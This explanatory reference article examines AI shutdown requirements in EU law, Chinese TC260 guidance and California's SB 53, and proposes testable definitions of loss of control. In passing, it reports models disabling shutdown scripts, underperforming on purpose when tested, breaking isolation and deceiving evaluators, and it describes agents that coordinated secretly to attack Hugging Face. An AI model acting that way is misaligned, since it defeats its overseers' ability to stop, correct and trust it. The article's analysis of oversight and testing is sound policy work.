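# Shutdown requirements in AI standards: defining loss of control and testing the off-switch

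## Terms and instruments: how a policy phrase becomes a test

A shutdown requirement obliges an organisation to be able to stop an AI system it builds or uses. Such requirements appear in laws, technical standards and voluntary guidance, usually alongside a broader requirement that people keep control of AI. Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, though the wording differs between texts. A shutdown mechanism, or off-switch, is the technical and organisational means by which an authorised person or an automatic rule stops the system.

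A broad demand for human control is hard to check. Clause 5(f) of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications, requires that final control over AI belong to humans and that AI applications not escape human control. TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, released the draft for comment in January 2026. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps) to read complaints, decide who gets refunds and order the payments. The engineer who builds the agent's off-switch and the auditor who decides whether the shop complies can't measure "final control", so they need narrower statements that still trace back to it.

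### From principle to evidence

A policy principle states an aim and leaves open who must do what. A legal duty applies that aim to a named party and a class of systems, but its wording is often just as loose. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) point out in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not specify what makes oversight effective, and that the company supplying the system has to judge this from the risk. According to *Making digital regulation work* (2025), the legislator deliberately kept the high-risk requirements abstract and relied on technical standards to make them prescriptive.

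The wording of a clause in a standard has to meet a stricter test. The joint drafting rules of the two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2021), define a requirement as a set of "objectively verifiable criteria" that anyone claiming conformance must meet. The rules ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, and "adequate means of stopping the agent" would be subjective too. Wherever possible, requirements should specify performance rather than design. For example, a standard for tables should set criteria for strength and stability rather than prescribe four wooden legs. For the shop, "the screen shall show a red stop button" is a design requirement, and a disconnected button would satisfy it. "An authorised employee shall be able to halt all refunds" is a performance requirement. According to the rules, however, performance requirements can miss an important feature,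 and testing them can be long and expensive.

An acceptance criterion then defines what counts as a pass. For the refund agent, it might be that no payment leaves the shop's account more than ten seconds after the stop command, with 200 refunds waiting in the queue. (These figures are invented.) Stop time runs from the start of the unwanted behaviour until its effects cease, so timing from the command leaves out the time staff took to notice the behaviour.

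A test method sets out how to check whether a product meets a requirement. Pouget and Zuhdi give an example from a mature field, the European Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It specifies how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics to record and which thresholds the product must exceed. A stop test for an AI system requires the same decisions. For example, twenty successful stops by the engineer who built the mechanism are weaker evidence than twenty by the employee who will be on duty at night.

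Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a standard may not specify a product's reliability if no known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. "The agent shall never resist a stop" has this problem, since no finite number of successful stops establishes "never". A drafter can instead make the weaker demand that the agent stop successfully in a stated number of trials under stated conditions.

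Somebody has to judge the evidence a test produces. This work is called conformity assessment, the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), guidance that has since become the standard ISO/IEC 17007:2026, divides it into a sequence of functions. The assessor selects what to examine, determines by testing or inspection how it performs, reviews whether that work was adequate, decides whether the object meets the requirements, and issues a statement if it does. The supplier, a customer or an independent body may carry out the assessment. The draft advises standards writers to leave that choice open and to keep the assessment rules in a separate document from the requirements. A standard can therefore contain a good stopping requirement but leave it to a law, a contract or a certification scheme to specify who must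 check it.

### The legal force of each text

A standard has binding force only when legislation or a contract refers to it, and Europe and China make that connection differently.

The AI Act is the binding text in the EU. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended it in 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 32* page reproduces the version consolidated as at 27 July of that year. Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI draft at the Commission's request, are voluntary. Under the European Union's *Article 40*, in its original 2024 wording, the law presumes that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference the Official Journal has published. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the product does not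 conform.

The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard that does not cover stopping would give a provider no presumption about stopping. An unpublished draft gives no presumption either, however closely a company follows it. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* notes that the effect depends on publication in the Official Journal. An undated European Commission page lists human oversight among the subjects the standards bodies were still working on. The Commission can also adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption within the same limit, according to its *Article 41* page.

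China's national standards are either mandatory (prefix GB) or recommended (prefix GB/T). Under the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in force since 1 January 2018, companies must implement mandatory standards, and nobody may make, sell, import or provide products or services that fall short of them. The state only encourages the use of recommended standards, but they become binding on a company that publicly claims to follow them. Article 27 requires companies to announce which standards they implement, and their products and services must then meet the technical requirements of those standards. Under Article 36, a company that misses the requirements it has announced bears civil liability.

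The business publication China Briefing reports that regulators frequently use GB/T standards as the benchmark for compliance with binding laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, and expects such standards to appear in procurement requirements before they become compulsory. The statutes give this practice little support. Xi and Liu (郗 and 柳, 2026) reviewed China's cybersecurity laws and regulations and found that they seldom refer to technical standards, that most references are to a few mandatory ones, and that the wording is often too vague to identify the kind of standard meant. A company may have to ask the regulator whether a particular GB/T clause on shutdown counts against it.

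TC260 also publishes practice guides, which rank below national standards. The January 2026 draft is one of these guides. So is a May 2026 ethics guide, which "does not create new rules", according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*. The guides still matter because they can precede standards. When TC260 issued its *网络安全标准实践指南* (2023), a guide to assessing data-security risks, it was already preparing a national standard, and its notice said that experience with the guide could inform that standard. TC260 released another guide, on deploying and using agents, on 1 July 2026, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*.

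Voluntary frameworks are even looser. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its users are supposed to document the consequences of risks and set criteria for which risks they accept, but Pouget and Zuhdi find no meaningful guidance in it on how to do either. A company could adopt such a framework in full and still have no figure for how quickly its agent must stop.

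### "Shall" and "should"

In a standard, the verb shows whether a provision is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without excluding others, so an application can ignore every "should" and still conform. Readers used to legislation may misread "must", which in ISO and IEC documents refers to an outside constraint, such as a law of nature or a country's legal rules, and creates no requirement of the standard itself.

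Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warn that if a claim comes to court, judges may hold that a company knew of a standard's recommendations and should have followed them, even though they were not strictly required. They advise drafting committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out.

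Under clause 6.5(d) of TC260's January 2026 draft, on emergency shutdown, an operator facing a major security incident "shall should" be able to shut down. Chinese standards use 应 for "shall" and 宜 for "should", and the draft prints the two characters side by side. This looks like an editing slip in a text out for comment, where one character was meant to replace the other. Until TC260 deletes one, an auditor cannot tell whether an operator without an off-switch has failed a requirement or only departed from a recommendation.

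### Who has to stop what

A duty to stop "the AI" could apply to a model, an application or an agent. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI application is an AI system used for a purpose in a real setting, and TC260's draft takes a similar definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 5339. In the same draft, an agent perceives its surroundings, decides and acts towards a goal, generally with memory, planning and the use of tools. The refund agent is all three, because it is a model inside an application that acts through a payment service.

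Stopping one part of an AI application does not necessarily stop the others. In the case of a shop that uses an AI agent to issue refunds, if the model's developer cuts off access, every other application that relies on the same access loses it too, while refunds the agent has already ordered may still go out. If the shop withdraws the agent's permission to make payments, no more money leaves, though the model may keep producing refund decisions that have no effect. Cutting off the model comes close to stopping a chatbot that only displays text, but agents are harder to stop because their effects lie in other systems.

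The duty also falls on different organisations. The provider develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. A provider can build in a stop command and document it, but does not usually monitor the shop's refunds. The deployer sees the damage first and can assign someone to act on it, but can use only the controls it was given. If a rule applies only to the provider, nobody on site may have the authority to use the stop function. A rule that applies only to the deployer may lead to a written shutdown procedure for a system that has no stop function.

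TC260's draft divides the roles differently. Despite its name, the "construction and deployment" party (建设部署方) is nearer to a European provider than to a deployer, because it designs, develops, tests and installs the system. The "operation and management" party (运行管理方) runs and monitors the product and usually deals with users directly. This role resembles the European deployer's when a company runs the system for its own business, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public may fill this role and also be the provider.

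The word "stop" needs the same care. Blocking one suspicious refund stops an action, but the agent carries on with the next complaint. Suspending the service keeps new cases out and preserves everything needed to resume. A shutdown ends the application's operation until someone decides to restart it. Retirement is permanent, and in TC260's draft it is deliberately slow. Clause 6.7 has the operator assess the effects, inform users and the authorities, and let users finish moving elsewhere before the service ends, because an abrupt stop could injure people or damage property. Model files must then become impossible to restore or load. A company with an excellent retirement plan may therefore have no emergency stop, and following the retirement steps in an emergency would take too long.

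### One clause taken apart

TC260's draft gives humans final control in clause 5(f) and makes that principle more specific in two later clauses. Clause 6.1(g) lists measures to plan in advance, namely one-button takeover by a person, return to an earlier version, and emergency shutdown. Clause 6.5(d), which covers operation, requires an emergency plan and prompt control of security incidents. For major incidents, it also requires the ability to return to an earlier version and either to shut down in an emergency or to switch to a backup product or service. These requirements are much closer to something testable than "final control", but they do not yet amount to a test.

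| What the tester needs to know | What the draft provides | A possible completion for the refund agent (all figures invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | No operator. Clause 6.1(h) calls for one person with primary responsibility for the application's security, who may not be on duty | The payments manager on shift, or the on-call engineer |
| What stops | The product or service, or else a switch to a backup | Every refund the agent has ordered that has not yet left the account, and every new one |
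| On what condition | A "major" security incident, which the clause does not define; a note elsewhere points to a separate emergency-response guide | Refunds above €5,000 within ten minutes, or the manager's own judgement |
| How fast | "Promptly" | An alarm within one minute of the limit being passed; no payment later than ten seconds after the command |
| With what proof | Clause 6.3 lists tests of generated content, of collisions by physical devices and of major decisions, but none of the shutdown | Twenty consecutive stops at peak load, confirmed from the payment service's own log |

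Because of the "or" in the second row, a shop that switches customers to a backup service has met the wording of the clause, even if the original agent is still running in the background and still has its payment permissions. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this. A tester who checks only that customers can reach the backup would pass the application, while one who reads the payment log might fail it.

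The figures in the last column cannot be derived from the clause, and a general standard for AI applications could hardly supply them. Stopping within ten seconds may be more than fast enough for an agent that sends a few small refunds an hour, but far too slow for one that trades securities. Somebody has to set the number based on how much harm the application can do before it stops, and write down the reasoning so that an auditor can challenge it.

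## Deciding what counts as loss of control

A requirement to stop within ten seconds means little until people agree which events call for a stop. "Loss of control" covers at least two kinds of event. In an operational failure, an AI system exceeds its authority and nobody stops it in time, but people regain control with tools they already have. For example, the shop's refund agent might start paying every complaint in full, with nobody noticing until morning, when an engineer switches it off. In a lasting escape, people cannot regain control, for example because the system has copied itself to computers that its operator cannot reach. A tester can stage an operational failure in an afternoon, but nobody could safely stage a lasting escape.

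### Wording in Europe, California and the international report

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act.

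This definition sets no minimum duration and gives no figure for "reliably". Its wording covers a model that its developer cannot shut down for five minutes as well as one that nobody can ever shut down, although the chapter's concern with systemic risk suggests a focus on large-scale harm. The definition also does not specify whether people must lose all three abilities or only one. On the more natural reading one is enough, so a model that its developer can switch off but cannot correct would count. Because the definition concerns control of the model, it would not cover a case where the refund agent keeps sending out money while the model's developer retains full control of the model.

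The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term more narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely hard or impossible. The refund agent would not qualify however much money it lost, because an engineer could still switch it off.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable AI models, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Loss of control of such a model is a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. The law's separate definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Both provisions depend on the amount of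 harm and set no minimum duration, so a brief or lasting loss of control could fall under them.

### Three editions of the Chinese framework

The three editions of China's AI Safety Governance Framework describe loss of control differently. The framework is guidance that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has revised every September since 2024.

TC260 released the first version of its framework on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from the European standardisation expert's office in China. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in Prothom Alo, reports that TC260 did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

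TC260 published the second edition on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). It kept the scenario but put "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" at the start. The English wording is as quoted in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a research centre on security and strategy at Tsinghua University. TC260 also added a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, whose stated purpose was to prevent "uncontrolled risks that could threaten the survival and development of humanity".

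Both editions describe a lasting escape, or the beginnings of one. A tester can check for parts of the scenario, because rented servers, new accounts and copied model files all leave records. But self-awareness has no accepted test, and "competing with humans for control" describes a relationship between AI and humanity that would not appear in any log.

The remedies in the 2025 edition are more practical. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a control can stop a system that its operator can still reach, but not copies the system has already made of itself elsewhere. The off-switch therefore has to work while the problem is still an operational failure.

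The 2025 edition also uses "loss of control" in a third sense. CISS quotes a passage on loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in which extremists learn from an AI system how to make them. The system may be doing exactly what its user asks, so a shutdown test would not measure this danger.

TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on 新华网, the state news agency's site. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle on preventing loss of control but changes its content. The example of a prominent risk under that principle is now "agent behaviour out of control" (智能体行为失控). The principle calls for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and retains the aim that AI always remain under human control.

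Clause 2.1.1(d) of the same document describes such behaviour. It covers models that, to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators or refuse users' instructions. The two earlier editions described AI obtaining outside resources as a speculative future possibility, but this edition lists it among the faults of present models.

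In a boxed passage, TC260 cites industry reports that individual models kept working after users told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models reportedly performed worse on purpose when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of isolation and entered real external systems. TC260 does not name the models. It concludes that such behaviour challenges the controllability and interruptibility of AI and the validity of safety evaluations. Off-switch tests may also be unreliable if a model can detect them, because it may stop during the test but not in service.

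The third edition still includes lasting escape from human control, but in a different category. TC260 classifies refusal to shut down as an inherent risk, meaning a weakness of the model itself, and escape from human control as a "derived" risk, meaning one of AI's effects on society. In the preface, TC260 also raises the concern that self-improving AI may develop at a speed and in a direction that humans cannot control.

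Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in an interview with the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He said that since late 2025, large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what agents do in virtual space now affects the physical world. He also said that the framework is not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

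It is hard to tell how much weight Chinese regulators give to the lasting escape. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the 2025 edition and note that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, which they expect to continue. But they also point out that human control comes first in the edition's list of principles for trustworthy AI.

### "Operational loss of control"

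In May 2026 China's cyberspace regulator, economic planner and industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting improper agent behaviour, intervening in it, blocking it and recovering from it. An organisation can practise all four tasks on a misbehaving refund agent but could not recover from a lasting escape, so the agencies fairly clearly meant misbehaviour that can be corrected.

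The policy came five months after Li Qiang, the law professor who wrote the Tsinghua CISS glossary entry, found no definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature. He proposed one, under which control is lost if an AI system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene in its operation.

The "or" makes this definition so broad that every ordinary error would count as loss of control. A refund agent that misreads a single complaint, for example, has failed to do what people intended. Replacing "or" with "and" makes the definition more useful for testing. Loss of control then means that the system does something it should not and people fail to catch or stop it.

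Some researchers prefer to grade loss of control by degree rather than set a single threshold. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a report that compared definitions from AI research, aviation, the nuclear industry and cybersecurity, and proposed three grades: Deviation, Bounded Loss of Control and Strict Loss of Control. The middle grade covers failures that can be very large but still have limits.

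The table compares what each text would let a tester observe.

| Text | Force | Meaning | What a tester could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary | Wording fits both | Whether the developer can direct the model, change it and switch it off |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | None | Lasting escape | Early signs only, such as attempts at self-copying in a closed environment |
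| California's SB 53, 2025 | Law | Wording fits both, above a threshold of harm | Deaths, injuries or damage after the event |
| Chinese framework, 2024 and 2025 editions | Guidance | Lasting escape | Copied model files and newly acquired resources |
| Chinese framework, 2026 edition | Guidance | Both, in separate categories | Disabled shutdown scripts, unauthorised permissions, breaches of isolation |
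| Chinese policy on agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Operational failure | Whether staff detect, block and recover from a deliberately planted fault |

### Four conditions for an operational failure

This reference divides the operational meaning of loss of control into four conditions that a tester can check. None of the texts above contains this division.

1. The system acts outside its authorised scope. The tester compares a log of its actions with a written list of what it may do.
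2. Nobody who can order a stop learns of this in time. The tester compares the time of the first unauthorised action with the time at which the alarm reached a person.
3. The system does not carry out a stop order within the stated time. The tester measures from the order to the system's last new action.
4. Effects continue after the stop. The tester looks at the systems on which the agent acted, such as the payment service's own log.

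An operational loss of control has occurred if the system left its scope and at least one of the other three conditions holds. Leaving the scope is an incident, but if people notice it promptly and stop it completely, they have kept control.

A stop order should also end the system's authority to act. If the written scope includes that rule, an agent that keeps acting past the time limit is outside its scope, even if each refund it makes would have been acceptable a minute earlier. The definition then also covers a well-behaved agent that keeps running after a manager orders it to stop for business reasons.

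The first condition refers to a scope because nobody orders an agent's actions one by one. Li suggests that international law's two tests for whether a state controls an armed group could apply to AI by analogy. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as finance, train, equip or support it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. Under the effective-control test, the refund agent would be out of control from its first refund, because no employee ordered that payment. A shop that sets the agent's task and limits in a written scope has something closer to overall control.

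Framework 3.0 seems to include similar controls. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, reports that the framework's appendix on agents calls for each agent to have its own identity and the minimum permissions it needs. The appendix also says that when an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and clear any processes left running. The permissions can serve as the written scope, and leftover processes are a common reason an agent's effects continue after a stop.

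### The refund agent under the four conditions

The invented limits given earlier for the refund agent also apply here: €5,000 of refunds in ten minutes, an alarm within one minute, and a halt to refunds and payments within ten seconds of a stop order.

A faulty software update makes the agent approve every complaint, and its refunds exceed the limit at 14:00:00. The alarm reaches the manager at 14:00:40, and she orders a stop at 14:01:30. The agent orders no more refunds, and the last payment goes out at 14:01:36. The shop has lost some money and must investigate the update, but it has kept control, so the application passes.

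Now suppose everything is the same up to the stop order. Three seconds later, the agent's screen shows "stopped", and the agent orders nothing more. But it had already sent 60 refunds to the payment service, which issues them one after another until 14:05:30. The application fails because effects continued for almost four minutes beyond the limit, though a tester who read only the agent's own log would have passed it.

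These conditions miss the situation where the manager gets the alarm on time but then hesitates for an hour. No stop order has been ignored, yet money keeps leaving the account. A limit on total stop time closes that gap because the total includes the manager's hesitation. In the passing case, the stop time was 96 seconds, including 50 for her decision.

A company can also make the conditions easy to satisfy by writing a broad scope. If an agent has permission to refund any amount to anyone, no refund it issues can exceed its authority. An auditor therefore has to judge whether the scope is reasonable for the job before checking whether the agent stayed inside it.

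### Whether the operational meaning is too small

Someone worried about a lasting escape could object that this definition treats a grave risk as a service fault. Sixty late refunds are a nuisance, while the 2025 edition of the Chinese framework mentions threats to human survival. An application could pass every test above even if its model could one day evade its operators. The pass certificate might even do harm if managers or regulators took it as evidence that the larger danger was under control.

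Experts disagree along similar lines about real incidents. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes two reactions to this and similar cases. Much of the AI safety community saw a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They expected agents to learn to reason covertly and such incidents to become more frequent and damaging. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions.

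The main reply to the objection is that an untestable definition cannot be enforced. If a rule forbids AI to compete with humanity for control, any company can claim to comply and no auditor can show otherwise, whereas an auditor can check a rule that payments must stop within ten seconds. An agent that keeps making payments after that fails, whether the cause is a full queue, a programming error or a hidden goal of its own.

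Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* takes the same practical approach, recommending a "stand-down drill" in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it no longer has access to systems and has stopped acting. A defence buyer can ask for this drill without deciding whether contested predictions of much greater loss of control are right.

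The Hugging Face incident also shows that an operational failure can be large. Homeland Security News Wire reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were clearly acting outside their authorised scope. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. On any sensible time limit, the people who could have ordered a stop learned of it too late. The incident therefore meets the definition of an operational loss of control, but it was not a lasting escape, because OpenAI could still act to contain the agents.

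The reply works as an argument about how to write requirements, but it does not show that stop tests cover the larger risk. According to AI as Normal Technology, known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but controlling more capable agents is still unsolved. A successful stop is evidence about one version of an application, with the permissions it had on the day of the test. Separate tests are needed to find out whether its model could copy itself, hide its abilities or disable a shutdown script. A new model or wider permissions can change the results of both kinds of test.

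## What European Union law and standards require

In the EU, only high-risk AI systems must have a stop function. The AI Act lists these systems in two annexes. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and Annex III covers sensitive uses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. Refund decisions appear in neither annex, so the Act does not require the shop to give its refund agent an off-switch.

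Hiring is a better example here. Suppose an employer buys an agent that reads job applications, scores the candidates and emails invitations and rejections. The company that sells the agent is the provider and the employer is the deployer. (All figures for this agent are invented.)

### The "stop" button in Article 14

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do. They must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard, override or reverse an output. Under point (e) of paragraph 4, they must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.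 Overriding an agent's rejection of a candidate changes one decision, but only the power in point (e) lets overseers stop the agent from rejecting more candidates.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) qualifies this duty. Overseers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue about how elaborate the stop has to be. The provider may also either build an oversight measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to put in place. For example, the hiring agent's manual could tell the employer to revoke the agent's access to the mail server in an emergency. This would work only if someone at the employer had the necessary rights and had practised the step.

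Because of the "or" in point (e), a provider could also claim that holding back individual emails counts as intervening, so it need not supply a way to stop the system completely. The stated purpose of Article 14 counts against this reading. Oversight has to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an agent that resumes discriminating after each intervention still poses the risk. The courts have not ruled on this because the article does not apply until December 2027.

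### What the article leaves open

Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system. If the hiring agent sends 40 rejections a minute and takes five minutes to halt, 200 people receive a rejection after the overseer has pressed the button. The employer can write again to retract those rejections, but a hospital cannot take back a wrong dose from a medical device. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" suggests a shorter limit for the device but gives no figure for either system.

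It is also unclear how much has to stop. The duty concerns "the system", and an email the agent has already handed to an outside mail service is arguably an output of the system rather than part of it. On that reading, the agent has halted even if the mail service keeps delivering rejection emails for another hour. A careful provider should assume that the duty covers those emails too, since the purpose of oversight is to reduce harm to people.

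The deployer decides who operates the stop button. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not require one of them to be on duty whenever the agent is running. The AI Act also sets no minimum number of people for stopping a system, although for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it.

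The Act does not define a safe state either. Halting the hiring agent halfway through a vacancy might leave half the applications unread when the deadline passes, which would harm those candidates even though the agent had stopped. A safe halt would probably have to hold back unsent rejections and pass the remaining applications to a recruiter.

The Act's testing requirements are stricter than Article 14 alone suggests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the ability to halt a system in a safe state among the key requirements, and notes that standards to guide compliance testing were still in development. But Article 9 already requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article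 14. On a natural reading, the provider therefore needs a measurable criterion for the stop function and a test result. Showing that a stop button exists would not be enough, though the provider chooses the metric and threshold.

Until harmonised standards exist, companies can use national guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline*, which Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) issued in December 2025 to explain Article 14.

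### Suspending, disabling and withdrawing

Point (e) concerns what overseers can do, and two other articles set out when a company has to act. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products already on sale). VDE, the German electrotechnical association, counts suspension among the deployer's oversight tasks.

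The duty to suspend use takes effect usefully early, because the deployer need not wait for harm or prove a defect. But suspension is an organisational act, so an employer can tell its recruiters to stop using a hiring agent while the agent keeps processing applications in the background. To comply in substance, the employer also needs a technical way to stop the agent, and it depends on the provider for this unless it can revoke the agent's permissions itself. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. An auditor can compare those logs with the time of the suspension to check whether the agent stopped.

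Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has sold, as appropriate, if it has reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act. Under the European Union's definitions, withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, so it does not affect copies already in use. A recall covers those copies, which are returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled.

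Article 20 does not require the provider to have a remote switch. The provider can disable the hiring agent in minutes if it runs on the provider's servers, but if employers run it on theirs, the provider may be able to do little more than send them an urgent message. The trigger for disabling a system is non-conformity with the Act. A system that conforms but becomes dangerous in use falls under the article's second paragraph, which requires the provider to investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

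Under Article 79, when a market surveillance authority finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it can set a deadline of no more than 15 working days for correction, withdrawal or recall. That limit may be reasonable for removing a product from the market, but it doesn't indicate how quickly a running agent should halt.

### Dates after the Omnibus

None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The duties for Annex III systems, including the hiring agent, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The legislator said it postponed them because standards and national authorities were late.

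Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market without an adequate stop function. Replacing the agent's underlying model with a more capable one might well count as a significant change. If so, vendors that update their models often would soon lose the exemption.

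The Omnibus also narrowed which systems need a stop function under the Act. AI in a product is high-risk only if, among other conditions, it is a safety component or is itself the product. Under the new recitals, a function that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance is not a safety function. A component whose failure endangers people still counts as a safety component. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection and where certain duties under the AI Act can therefore be limited. It can limit Articles 14 and 20, among other provisions, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

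Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules on stopping machines, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who assesses the stop function

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Under the procedure in Annex VI of the AI Act's 2024 text, it checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. No outsider has to test the stop button before an employer first uses a hiring agent. An employer that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, so the same company designs, assesses and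 operates the stop button.

Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The oversight standard does not exist yet, so these providers cannot qualify for self-assessment through harmonised standards. The hiring agent's provider assesses itself either way, but without a standard it has to show by its own reasoning that the agent's stop function satisfies Article 14.

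AI in an Annex I product goes through the assessment that the product's own law prescribes. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that adding high-risk AI does not automatically require assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where the product law allows it. To ease a shortage of assessors, notified bodies already working under those product laws may also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, before the duties for these products begin.

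The weakness of self-assessment is that a provider under commercial pressure both sets the criteria and judges whether its own system meets them. However, the provider can test parts of the system that an outsider would struggle to reach, such as the queue between the agent and the mail service. Regardless of who assesses the system, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. This is roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

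### The standards for oversight and risk

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting the standards that should make Article 14 concrete. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based. The table shows the standards' status in October 2026, and the prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
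|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026; Official Journal reference in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment since May 2026; publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight, including stopping | Draft published in August 2026; German comment period to 7 October 2026 |

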